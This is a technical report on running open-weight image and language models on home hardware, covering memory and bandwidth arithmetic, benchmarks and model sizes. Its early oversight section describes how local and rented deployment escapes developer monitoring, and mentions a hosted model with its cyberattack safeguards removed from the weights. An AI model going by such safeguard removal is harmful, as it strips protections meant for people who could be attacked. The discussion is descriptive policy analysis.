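# Running open-weight image and language models on consumer hardware: the capability gap, access and oversight

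## Open weights and the three places a model can run

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful output. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguishes the weights from the model's architecture. The architecture specifies how the program calculates with the weights, including what it multiplies and in which order. In practice, a finished model is one very large file of weights plus a fairly small program that runs an input through them. Producing the file is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing.

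This report covers image models, which turn a written description into a picture, and language models, which read and write text. Developers have published weights for both kinds, but not for the best-known products. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their GPT and Claude models private, so customers have to go through those companies to use them, as Lee (2026) points out in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*. A hosted model is one that people use over the internet, on machines that a provider controls.

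"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires a developer to publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use the system for any purpose. Many downloadable models do not meet these requirements. Meta's first LLaMA language model came with its weights and the code to run it, but its licence prohibited commercial reuse, as PBS notes in an explainer. DeepSeek and Alibaba released their models under less restrictive terms.

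Some critics think even this definition is too lax, because it lets developers withhold data they cannot legally share as long as they describe it. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that the training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. This is a fair point about who can study or rebuild a model, but it has little bearing on who can run or misuse one, because that requires only the weights and the code to run them.

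### Who can see the use, and who can stop it

A model can run on a provider's servers, on servers that the user rents, or on the user's own computer.

When a model runs on a provider's servers, the user's text goes to a data centre, where the provider's machines compute an answer and send it back. The provider can log or filter the exchange, replace the model, or close the user's account. If the weights are secret, the provider is either the developer or a company the developer has chosen, so the developer keeps some control over every use.

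With open weights, any company can be the provider, and the developer no longer has a say. Lee describes one such company, Maple AI, which offers several leading open-weight language models for $20 a month. It runs them inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading the data inside, and Lee says the company therefore cannot spy on conversations. Maple also accepts Bitcoin and offers a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the safeguards against cyberattack work removed from the weights. A company like this can still cut off a customer, but it has given up most of its means of knowing when it should.

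Unlike a chatbot subscriber, a user who rents a server pays for time on a machine with data-centre processors, copies the weights onto it and runs whatever software they like. The model's developer sees none of this activity. The rental company has an account and a payment record for the user and can switch the machine off, but it does not operate the model, so prompts and answers need not pass through any service of its own. To read them, it would have to look inside the rented machine. Whether it may or can do so depends on the contract and on how the user has set up the machine.

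Running a model locally means running it on the user's own computer. Once the download is complete, the model works without a network connection and nobody else is involved. A website can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. Any restraint the developer trained into the weights comes with the file, but the owner of the machine can try to remove it.

An open-weight model may still be too large to run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an ongoing collection of measurements, ranks some downloadable models among the most powerful in the world, and many models of that class are far too large for an ordinary PC. Someone without the hardware can still run them on a rented server, beyond the developer's control. The rental company then has billing records and can shut the server off, which isn't the case when a model is small enough to run at home.

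### How it began

Image models reached consumer hardware first. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the development of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that the company Stability AI released to researchers in August 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the model needed less than 10 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card and generated a 512 by 512 pixel image in a few seconds. The public release followed on 22 August, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). Anyone could then download the weights under a licence that allowed commercial use and made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the memory requirement at 6.9 GB. The package included a safety classifier, a second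 model that removes unwanted images. It was on by default, but the company noted that users could readily adjust its settings.

Language models followed about six months later, partly by accident. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Within days someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported. Meta defended its release strategy, but it had no way to recall the files. Meta's own code for running the models needed Nvidia hardware, which most laptops lack. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits. Willison (2026) quotes Gerganov's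 original note that he had "hacked" it together in an evening. The programmer Simon Willison had the 7-billion-parameter version working on a laptop that night and the 13-billion version the next morning. Meta had reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Willison was excited, but he warned in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) that companies like OpenAI lost the limited control they had had over how people used such models once the models could run on a private laptop.

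### How much memory a model takes

Gerganov's trick worked because the size of a model follows from simple arithmetic. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation rounds these numbers more coarsely so they can be stored in fewer bits, which makes the file smaller but loses some of the model's accuracy.

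| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 12 GB | 6 GB | 3 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 700 GB | 350 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger. The formula gives 3.5 GB for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA at 4 bits and 6.5 GB for the 13-billion-parameter one, but Willison found 4 GB and just under 8 GB. Most of the difference is scaling factors, extra numbers the program needs to turn the rounded weights back into usable ones.

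A running model also needs memory for its intermediate results, and the amount depends heavily on the software. In *Speed is all you need*, Google engineers Lee and Sarokin (2023) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a high-end phone in under 12 seconds per image, using 2,093 MB for the weights and only 84 MB for everything else. Ten months earlier, Stability AI had quoted 6.9 GB for a near-identical version on a PC. The table's figures are therefore minimums. At 16 bits per parameter, Stable Diffusion's 2.1 GB of weights correspond to about one billion parameters, a seventh as many as in the smallest LLaMA.

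### What a home machine has

A home computer has several kinds of memory, which differ in how much data they hold and in their memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that can move from the memory to the processor.

Video memory (VRAM) sits on the graphics card next to the graphics processor. It is fast but scarce. Nvidia's top consumer card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB at 1,792 GB/s, according to PNY's *NVIDIA GeForce Linecard* (2025). Only 0.37% of the machines surveyed in January by Valve (2026), the company behind the game store Steam, had one. The mid-range RTX 5070 has 12 GB at 672 GB/s, according to PCGamesN. *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) reports that the RTX 5070 narrowly became the most common card on Steam in November 2026, after tying the month before with the older RTX 3060, which also has 12 GB.

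Valve's totals for video memory look better than that, but there is reason to doubt them. In July 2026, 16 GB became the most common amount for the first time, at 25.90% of machines against 25.32% for 8 GB. HotHardware doubts that this reflects real graphics cards, because the most popular individual models all have less. It suspects that Steam is counting memory that built-in graphics chips share with the rest of the computer. Notebookcheck reported that Valve had already fixed faults in its video-memory reporting earlier in the year. At the top end, tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* gives 5.43% of machines with 24 GB. It is safe to say that an ordinary gaming PC has between 8 and 16 GB. Households in general have less, because Steam's users are people who play games on their computers.

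According to the table, a 12 GB card comfortably holds a 6-billion-parameter model at 8 bits but cannot hold a 30-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the RTX 5090 holds the 30-billion-parameter model with room to spare but has slightly too little memory for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Unified memory is a single pool shared by the main processor and the graphics processor, as in Apple's chips. It holds far more than a graphics card does and is still fast. The Mac Studio desktop that Apple (2026) announced in August comes with up to 128 GB at 614 GB/s, or up to 512 GB at 1.2 TB/s with the larger M5 Ultra chip. In theory, the 512 GB version can hold a 700-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which is far more than any consumer graphics card can hold. However, it is a specialist's machine, and supply has been unreliable. Apple had withdrawn the 512 GB option from the previous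 model as a memory shortage worsened in 2026, according to iClarified (2026).

Ordinary memory (RAM) serves the main processor in most PCs. In Valve's January survey, 40% of machines had 16 GB and 38% had 32 GB, while fewer than 5% had 64 GB or more. These amounts may be shrinking. The share of 32 GB machines fell by more than 5% in the October survey, and Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* raises the possibility that AI data centres' demand for components is now affecting gamers, though one month's change in a sampled survey is weak evidence. RAM is also much slower than video memory. Two channels of current DDR5 modules, the usual desktop arrangement, deliver about 90 GB/s.

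The disk is the largest and slowest store, at roughly 7 to 14 GB/s for a fast solid-state drive. In January, about 38% of the machines on Steam had less than 250 GB free, too little to save a 700-billion-parameter model at 4 bits without first freeing space.

Reading a 15 GB model through once takes about 0.008 seconds from the memory of an RTX 5090, 0.17 seconds from ordinary RAM, and 2 seconds from a drive that reads 7 GB/s. A language model has to read its weights again for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a model that fits on a machine can still be too slow to be useful. In the week after llama.cpp appeared, one enthusiast got the smallest LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, and it produced one token about every ten seconds.

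## Why pictures need arithmetic and text needs memory speed

A language model reads its weights again for every token it generates, so its speed on a home computer depends mainly on memory bandwidth. An image model goes through its weights only a few times per picture but does thousands of times as much arithmetic on each pass, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can do arithmetic.

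### How a language model writes

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones. The program splits the user's prompt into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, the processor multiplies the lists by that layer's weights, and a procedure called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. The last layer scores every possible next token, and the program picks one of the likelier ones.

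The model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all there from the start. The processor fetches each layer's weights once and applies them to every token in the prompt before moving on to the next layer. But the model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so the processor has to go through all the weights again for every new token.

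Text generation would be faster if the processor could keep the weights in its on-chip cache between tokens, but they don't fit. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top consumer card before the 5090, has about 72 MB of this cache, according to Nvidia's specifications. A model with 12 GB of weights is more than 150 times that size. By the time the card reaches the last layer, it has overwritten the first layer's weights in the cache, so it must fetch all the weights from video memory again for the next token.

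Attention uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, so the program must read data about them as well as the model's weights. Recomputing that data every time would be very wasteful. The program instead stores two lists of numbers per token in every layer, the "key" and the "value", in the KV cache, which grows as the text gets longer. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn calculates the cache's size for a model with 69 billion parameters as 2 lists × 80 layers × 8 sets per layer × 128 numbers × 1 byte, or about 164 kB per token. After 10,000 tokens the cache holds 1.6 GB. That is small next to 69 GB of weights at 8 bits, but at 100,000 tokens it would be 16 GB.

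Solmaz (2026), in *Theoretical Upper Bounds for LLM Throughput*, derives a ceiling on writing speed for a single conversation from these two quantities:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (weights in use + KV cache).

With bandwidth in GB/s and the other two in GB, the result is in tokens per second. The formula includes only the weights in use because some models use only some of their weights for each token. It leaves out the amount of memory, which only determines whether the model fits.

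### How an image model draws

An image generator runs several models in sequence. Baseten, a company that runs models for other businesses, lists three in its guide *Image Generation Inference Mechanics*: a text encoder, a denoising model and a decoder. *Z-Image*, the paper on an open-weight model of the same name from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, gives enough detail to trace how all three produce an image.

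1. The text encoder reads the prompt and turns it into numbers. *Z-Image* (2025) uses Qwen3-4B for this, a language model with 4 billion parameters. It only has to read, so one parallel pass is enough.
2. The program fills a compressed image with random noise. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has over a million pixels, too many to process directly, so the model works on a "latent" version, a grid of 128 by 128 positions. Grouping these into patches of two by two leaves 64 by 64, or 4,096 image tokens.
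3. The denoising model, which has 6.15 billion parameters, takes in all 4,096 tokens together with the encoded prompt. For each token it predicts the direction from noise towards a finished picture. The program moves every token part of the way and runs the model again on the result.
4. After the last step the decoder turns the latent grid back into pixels.

An image model updates every patch of a picture at the same time, and each update can use information from all the other patches. A language model also processes the tokens in a prompt in parallel.

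Image models usually take 30 to 50 steps, according to Baseten, and in each step the denoising model runs twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program combines the two results to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. A 50-step image therefore takes 100 passes through the model, and the standard version of Z-Image needs roughly that many. Its developers trained a faster version, Z-Image-Turbo, to imitate the standard one in 8 passes. They judge its pictures indistinguishable from the standard version's and often better. Baseten, however, says that few-step models in general produce noticeably worse output.

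Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost of an image is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × image tokens × passes + attention.

Attention compares every token with every other, so the arithmetic it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. It takes about 4 × layers × width × tokens² operations per pass, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. Z-Image has 30 layers and a width of 3,840. For a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, attention adds about 16% to the rest of the arithmetic. Doubling the image's height and width would quadruple the tokens and multiply attention's arithmetic by 16, making it more than a third of the total.

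### Operations per byte

A processor can only calculate with numbers that have arrived from memory. A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it needs per byte read. The processor's peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth is what *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) calls the ridge point. A task is memory-bound if its intensity is below the ridge point, because the arithmetic units run out of data, and compute-bound if it is above, because data arrives faster than the units can use it.

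Nvidia lists the RTX 4090, for example, with 24 GB of memory, 1,008 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and 165.2 trillion operations per second when the card multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results at 32 bits. Nvidia also lists much larger figures, up to 1,321 trillion for ordinary 4-bit arithmetic and twice that with a technique that skips zeros, but those don't apply to a normal 16-bit model. Dividing 165.2 trillion by 1,008 billion gives a ridge point of about 164 operations per byte.

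A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. When a language model writes a token, it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is one operation per byte, far below the card's ridge point of 164. When an image model of the same kind makes a pass over 4,096 image tokens, it uses each weight for all of them, so the intensity is 4,096 operations per byte, about 25 times the ridge point.

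These figures count only the weights. A processor also writes and rereads intermediate results, which lowers the true intensity. In *Hardware Characterization of Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Model Inference*, Fan and Skadron measured this intensity on an H100, a data-centre processor whose ridge point is about 295 according to Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*. Writing token by token used 1 to 10 operations per byte. Passes over a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens used 400 to 500, well below the 2,048 that the weights alone would suggest but still compute-bound. One of their models processes a whole text at once, as image models do with a picture. Its pass over 2,048 tokens took 108 milliseconds, only about seven times as long as an ordinary language model of the same size needed to write a single token.

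Reading even a short prompt can be compute-bound. Solmaz's approximate formula for the prompt length at which this starts, leaving out attention, is bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bandwidth). On the RTX 4090, this gives 164 tokens, a short paragraph, for 16-bit weights and 41 tokens for 4-bit weights.

A company with many customers can avoid most of the waste in generating text. If a hundred people are waiting for their next token, its processors can fetch each weight once and use it for all hundred, which raises the arithmetic intensity about a hundredfold. The processors still have to read each person's KV cache separately, so the gain shrinks in long conversations. Someone running a model alone at home usually has only one conversation going, so they don't get this benefit.

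### Two models of equal size on one graphics card

Suppose a language model and an image model each have 6 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, or 12 GB of weights, and both run on a card that has 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and can do 165 trillion operations per second.

Ignoring the KV cache, the language model needs 12 milliseconds per token to read its weights from memory and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate at most about 83 tokens per second (1,000 ÷ 12), and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

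Generating a 1,024-pixel image in 8 passes takes 2 × 6 billion × 4,096 × 8 ≈ 393 trillion operations. At the card's peak rate, these take 2.4 seconds, and attention adds another 0.4. Reading the 12 GB of weights eight times takes only 0.1 seconds. The card does as much arithmetic for this picture as for 32,768 tokens of text, but it reads the weights only as often as it would for eight tokens.

At equal size, the language model generates text faster than anyone can read it, at 83 tokens or about 60 English words a second. In the time the card needs for one picture, it can generate a long paragraph.

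Quantising the weights to 4 bits shrinks them to 3 GB and raises the ceiling for text to 333 tokens per second, but the image still takes 2.4 seconds because the number of operations is the same. *SVDQuant* (2024), a paper on compressing image models to 4 bits, explains why 4-bit weights alone don't make the arithmetic faster. The card can only multiply two numbers in the same format, so if the intermediate results still have 16 bits, it must convert each 4-bit weight back to 16 bits first.

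### The same models without a graphics card

Many home computers have no separate graphics card. Suppose one of them performs one trillion operations per second and reads system memory at 80 GB/s, slightly below the theoretical bandwidth of two-channel DDR5. The table leaves out attention and the KV cache.

| Task (6 billion parameters) | With the graphics card | Without it | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
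| Image, 1,024 pixels, 8 passes | 2.4 seconds | 393 seconds | 165 times |
| Text, 16 bits | 83 tokens/s | 6.7 tokens/s | 12.5 times |
| Text, 4 bits | 333 tokens/s | 27 tokens/s | 12.5 times |

Without the graphics card, the picture takes more than six and a half minutes, or over seven and a half with attention included, while the 4-bit language model still writes 27 tokens per second, faster than most people read. The image model slows by a factor of 165, the difference in arithmetic speed, but the language model slows only by the difference in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's marketing supports the smaller slowdown for language models. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 GPU Offers Up To 15X AI Throughput* that the company advertised the RTX 4090 as up to 15 times as fast as laptop processors on language models, and a company selling graphics cards has no reason to understate their advantage.

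An image model therefore needs a graphics processor, or something with similar arithmetic speed, but not much memory. A small language model runs acceptably on almost anything that can hold it, except when it has to read a long prompt. Reading an 8,000-token document with the 6-billion-parameter model takes about 96 trillion operations, which take just over half a second on the card and more than a minute and a half without it.

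Graphics cards also differ widely in how fast they read prompts. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured the wait for the first token after a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, using an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The wait was 0.45 seconds on the RTX 5090, 5.2 seconds on the RTX 5070 Ti and 9.7 seconds on the RTX 5060 Ti. Differences in arithmetic speed probably don't explain the whole 21-fold gap, since the same paper found the 5090 only 3.5 to 4.6 times as fast in overall throughput. Requests may have queued on the slower cards.

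### Large models and long reasoning

The language model in this example is as small as the image model. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 GB at 4 bits, which is more than the RTX 5090 can hold. If it did fit, the card's bandwidth would allow at most 51 tokens per second. In ordinary memory at 80 GB/s, the limit is 80 ÷ 35 ≈ 2.3 tokens per second.

At 2.3 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes a little over two minutes, which is tolerable because the user can read it as it appears. But many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user has to wait for all of it. Fan and Skadron note that the total time grows in proportion to the length of the output. At this speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 73 minutes, and a KV cache of the size Finn calculates would add almost two more. A long prompt also delays the first token.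 This model needs over 1,100 trillion operations to process an 8,000-token document, which takes nearly 19 minutes at one trillion per second.

The small model at 4 bits takes a little over six minutes to generate the same 10,000 tokens without a graphics card, and two minutes on the card even at 16 bits. Image models don't have this problem, because the user sets the number of steps in advance and a complicated picture takes as many as a simple one.

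### How well the formulas match measurements

New chips are a good test because manufacturers don't always improve memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed by the same amount. Apple's M5 has 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4 (153 GB/s against 120) and new circuits for multiplying matrices. Apple compared the two chips in similarly configured MacBook Pros, using six language models. The M5 generated text 19% to 27% faster, slightly less than the gain in bandwidth. It processed a 4,096-token prompt 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast, and it generated a 1,024-pixel image with the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX more than 3.8 times as fast. Apple has an interest in promoting its new chip, but it is unlikely to have invented such a modest gain in text generation.

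Nvidia's RTX 3090 Ti and RTX 4090 have the same memory bandwidth, but the 4090 has about twice the peak arithmetic at 16 bits. *Inverting the Streaming-Diffusion Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a system that edits video frames with an image model ran 83% faster on the 4090, at 55 frames per second against 30. The 4090 also has twelve times as much on-chip cache, which may explain part of the difference. The RTX 5090 provides stronger evidence that speed depends on arithmetic. It has 78% more bandwidth than the 4090 but only 34% more arithmetic, and it ran the system 35% faster. Much of the running time went to the text encoder, but both the encoder and the denoising model are limited by arithmetic in this system.

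Measurements also confirm that smaller weights alone don't speed up image generation. On the RTX 5090, *SVDQuant*'s method, which stores both the weights and the intermediate results in 4 bits, ran FLUX 3.1 times as fast as both the 16-bit original and a version with only the weights in 4 bits. Shrinking the weights alone had therefore gained no speed. In *Image diffusion speeds*, a user on Nvidia's developer forum reported a similar result for Z-Image-Turbo, which took 8.1 seconds per image with 16-bit weights and 9.1 seconds with 8-bit ones. Quantisation still helps a great deal when it lets a model fit in video memory. On a laptop with 16 GB of video memory, the 16-bit FLUX had to fetch its layers from ordinary memory one after another, and the 4-bit version was about ten times as fast.

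Absolute speeds fall well short of the ceilings, often by about half for images. *Asuka-FM* (2026) reports 84 trillion operations per second on an RTX 4090 while training an image model, 51% of the card's peak. If generation is about as efficient, the 8-pass image takes around 5.4 seconds, attention included, instead of 2.8. The website Local AI Master gives 2 to 3 seconds for Z-Image-Turbo on the same card. That would need almost perfect efficiency at 16 bits, so the figure either comes from a version with faster 8-bit arithmetic or is too optimistic.

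*Z Image Turbo W4A8*, a developer's compressed version of the model, reports more believable times for a much weaker machine, a laptop with an RTX 4060 and 8 GB of video memory. An image took about 14 seconds at 16 bits. The laptop cannot hold 12 GB of weights in video memory, so some of that time probably went into moving them. An image took about 7 seconds with 4-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, and about 6 with the official 8-bit version. The official file has roughly twice as many bytes to read but was slightly faster, as one would expect if reading isn't the bottleneck.

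Part of the lost time goes to small operations between the large matrix multiplications, such as rescaling a list of numbers or adding two lists together. These do little arithmetic per byte, so they are memory-bound even within a compute-bound model. Fan and Skadron profiled four models and found that the large multiplications ran near the hardware's limit but took up only 41% to 61% of the time in three of them and 38% in the fourth, which had a more fragmented design. Compiling the model can recover some of the remaining time by merging small operations, which avoids some trips to memory. The forum user cut the time per image from 12.1 to 8.1 seconds this way.

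Text generation falls short of its theoretical speed for a different reason. In Fan and Skadron's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits took about 15 milliseconds per token on the H100, or roughly 65 tokens per second, where the bandwidth formula allows more than 200. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes an even larger gap on a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors. Their combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s should let one user receive up to 3,047 tokens per second from the language model GLM-5, but in practice such servers "come nowhere close". SemiAnalysis blames latency rather than bandwidth. A graphics processor handles each token as a long series of separate jobs, and the memory sits idle while each one starts. When reading from memory takes only a fraction of a millisecond, these pauses take up most of the time.

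The same thing happens at home with small models. In Arcee AI's *llama.cpp Benchmarks*, the company's small language model Trinity Nano generated 189 tokens per second at 16 bits and 243 at 4 bits on an RTX 4090. That is a gain of 28%, while the formula predicts more than a threefold gain. The RTX 5090 has much higher bandwidth but was slower at both settings, with about 155 and 199 tokens per second. Evidently, the software or the pauses between jobs limited speed in these tests. am17an's *Optimizing Token Generation in llama.cpp's CUDA Backend* describes two ways to address this on Nvidia cards: merging several small jobs into one, and running independent jobs at the same time.

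Pauses matter much less for a large model in slow memory. The 70-billion-parameter model takes more than 400 milliseconds to read its weights for each token, so a few milliseconds of overhead add little. The bandwidth figure is the main source of error in the time estimate, because even a perfectly sequential read falls short of the advertised speed, as Solmaz points out. At 60 GB/s instead of 80, the 73-minute answer would take 97 minutes.

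## Why strong language models are larger than strong image models

Language and image models of equal size both run at a usable speed on a gaming PC, but people who want good results usually need a much larger model for language than for images. Most leading open image generators have 5 to 35 billion parameters, while the leading open language models have hundreds of billions.

### The sizes of current open models

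Developers of image systems usually quote only the size of the denoising model, or generator, and leave out the text encoder. Black Forest Labs does this in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which announces its newest freely downloadable model. The text encoder can be larger than the generator. MOSS-Image, for example, pairs a 5-billion-parameter generator with a 9-billion-parameter language model, according to 财讯网's *MOSS-Image 是什么？* (2026). HiDream-ai's *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the description published with another open model, lists both sizes for many systems. The figure for MiniMax's H3-Image comes from company press material in 财经网's *MiniMax H3-Image 开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (2026).

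| Open image model | Released | Generator (billions) | Text encoder (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Image | October 2026 | 5 | 9 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 | separate |
| Z-Image-Turbo | November 2025 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 7 | separate |
| HiDream-O1-Image | May 2026 | 8 | none |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32 | 24 |
| MiniMax H3-Image | November 2026 | 33.1 | separate |
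| HunyuanImage-3.0 | September 2025 | 80 (13 active) | none |

Most large language models have both a total and an active parameter count. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count includes only the weights each token passes through. Tencent gives 770 billion total and 49 billion active parameters for the preview version of its Hy4 model. It released the final weights in November (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026).

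| Open language model | Released | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 |
| Hy4 preview | September 2026 | 770 | 49 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 671 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 | 31 |

Baseten's *Image Generation Models* puts image models at a twentieth to a tenth of the size of frontier language models. For a model the size of Hy4 preview, that would be 39 to 77 billion parameters. FLUX.2 dev is in this range if its text encoder is included, but the newest small generators are far below it. FLUX 3 Image Klein has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Hy4 preview. Its generator needs 5.6 GB at 8 bits, while Hy4 preview needs 385 GB even at 4 bits.

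### What "comparable" can mean

Comparing these sizes is only meaningful if the models are about equally good at their jobs. No test grades both pictures and computer programs, so a more useful measure is how close each model comes to the best model of its own kind. Whether a model satisfies a professional user is a less useful measure because it depends on the professional.

The capability gap between image models is usually measured by asking people to choose between two pictures made from the same prompt. A formula borrowed from chess turns their votes into Elo ratings, where a 91-point lead means winning about 63% of comparisons. Baseten considers automatic scoring a rough guide at best, because it can diverge from what people prefer. Language models are mostly tested on questions with right and wrong answers, so their gap is measured in different units. Both gaps can be converted into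 time by asking how long ago the best model reached the same score.

If voters can hardly tell good pictures apart any more, this measure will make image models look close together even when some are more capable than others. It also doesn't show how large the best image models are. The evidence for the size difference comes from open models. HiDream-ai's tables give no parameter counts for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 or Google's Nano Banana 2.0, which are both closed, so the very best image models may be large too.

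### Does a larger image model draw better?

HiDream-ai has tested fairly directly how much a larger image model improves results, and the gains on two tests were very small. Its open model has 8 billion parameters, and its Pro version has more than 200 billion, over 25 times as many. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right number, colours and positions, the open model scored 0.90 and the Pro version 0.92. On a test of long English texts inside pictures, they scored 0.979 and 0.982.

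However, these are the developer's own results, on tests where scores are already near the maximum. Nearly every recent model in the comparison scores 0.99 or 1.00 on GenEval's single-object test, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The 8-billion model also scored slightly higher than GPT Image 2 on GenEval, yet a later version entered Artificial Analysis's public voting contest in eighth place. Voters evidently notice things that GenEval doesn't measure, and a larger model might do better on those.

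Newer image models have also improved while getting smaller. The first Qwen-Image had a 20-billion-parameter generator, and Qwen-Image-2.1 has a 7-billion-parameter one. In Black Forest Labs' own tests, FLUX 3 Image Klein beat its 9-billion-parameter predecessor by 91 Elo points at generating images and 70 at editing them, with 38% fewer parameters. However, a guide from the University of Virginia credits the growth from 12 billion parameters in FLUX to 32 billion in FLUX.2 with a dramatic improvement in quality. FLUX.2 also got a much better text encoder, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

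### Proposed reasons for the difference

A common explanation for image models' smaller size is that they work on a compressed version of the picture. Most open models shrink each side by a factor of 8, and *Qwen-Image-2.0* describes a model that shrinks it by 16, which leaves a quarter as many positions to process. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but it doesn't obviously save parameters, because the generator applies the same weights at every position. It may help indirectly, since the decoder fills in fine texture that the generator would otherwise have to learn. HiDream-O1-Image works directly on pixels, without a separate decoder, and has only 8 billion parameters, which is strong evidence that a small model doesn't need compression.

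Another explanation is that pictures leave more room for error. Many different pictures fit a prompt for a forest, and a slightly misplaced branch doesn't matter, whereas a program with one wrong character may not run at all. This is plausible, and the reliance on human voters fits it, but small image models now also do well where errors are easy to spot. On the Chinese version of the long-text test, training on the right material evidently matters more than size. Z-Image-Turbo scored 0.926 with a 6-billion-parameter generator, while FLUX.2 dev scored 0.757 with 32 billion parameters and the older FLUX.1 dev scored 0.005 with 12 billion.

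The need to store facts is probably a better explanation. To answer without looking anything up, a language model has to store names, dates, programming commands and much else in its weights. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how much they could recall. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. But by the same estimate, 7 billion parameters can hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, so encyclopaedic knowledge can't account for a model of 770 billion parameters. Rare facts might account for more of its size, because they appear only a few times in training and the model stores them less efficiently.

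Image generation also requires facts, but a language model can supply them. HiDream-ai provides a "prompt agent" that works out the implied knowledge and the layout, then writes a more explicit prompt for the image model. The version that runs locally uses Gemma 4 31B, a language model almost four times the size of the image model. Someone who already knows what the picture should contain can write the detailed prompt and skip this step.

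The last explanation is that a small gain in reliability, which might not matter much in a single answer, matters a great deal in a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the task, it finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this by giving language models all the necessary numbers and instructions, so that they only had to keep a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. This is good evidence that size helps with long tasks for reasons other than knowledge. The simple calculation is too pessimistic for real work, though, because a model can often test its work and fix mistakes.

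An image model also works in steps, but each step revises the whole picture, so later steps can repair some, but not all, earlier errors. Baseten notes that the first few steps settle the outline, and a model halfway through drawing a cat won't switch to a dog.

Image developers have another reason to keep their models small, because the computation needed for a picture grows in proportion to the number of parameters used. On the graphics card from the earlier example, a generator that used 200 billion parameters in every pass would need about 80 seconds for an 8-pass picture and over 16 minutes for a 100-pass one, even if the card had enough memory. If the larger model scores only 0.02 points higher on GenEval, its developer has little reason to publish it.

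The explanations based on facts and long tasks have the best experimental support, but the experiments covered only language models. Nobody has trained matched series of image and language models to measure how much each factor contributes to the difference in size.

### Exceptions to the pattern

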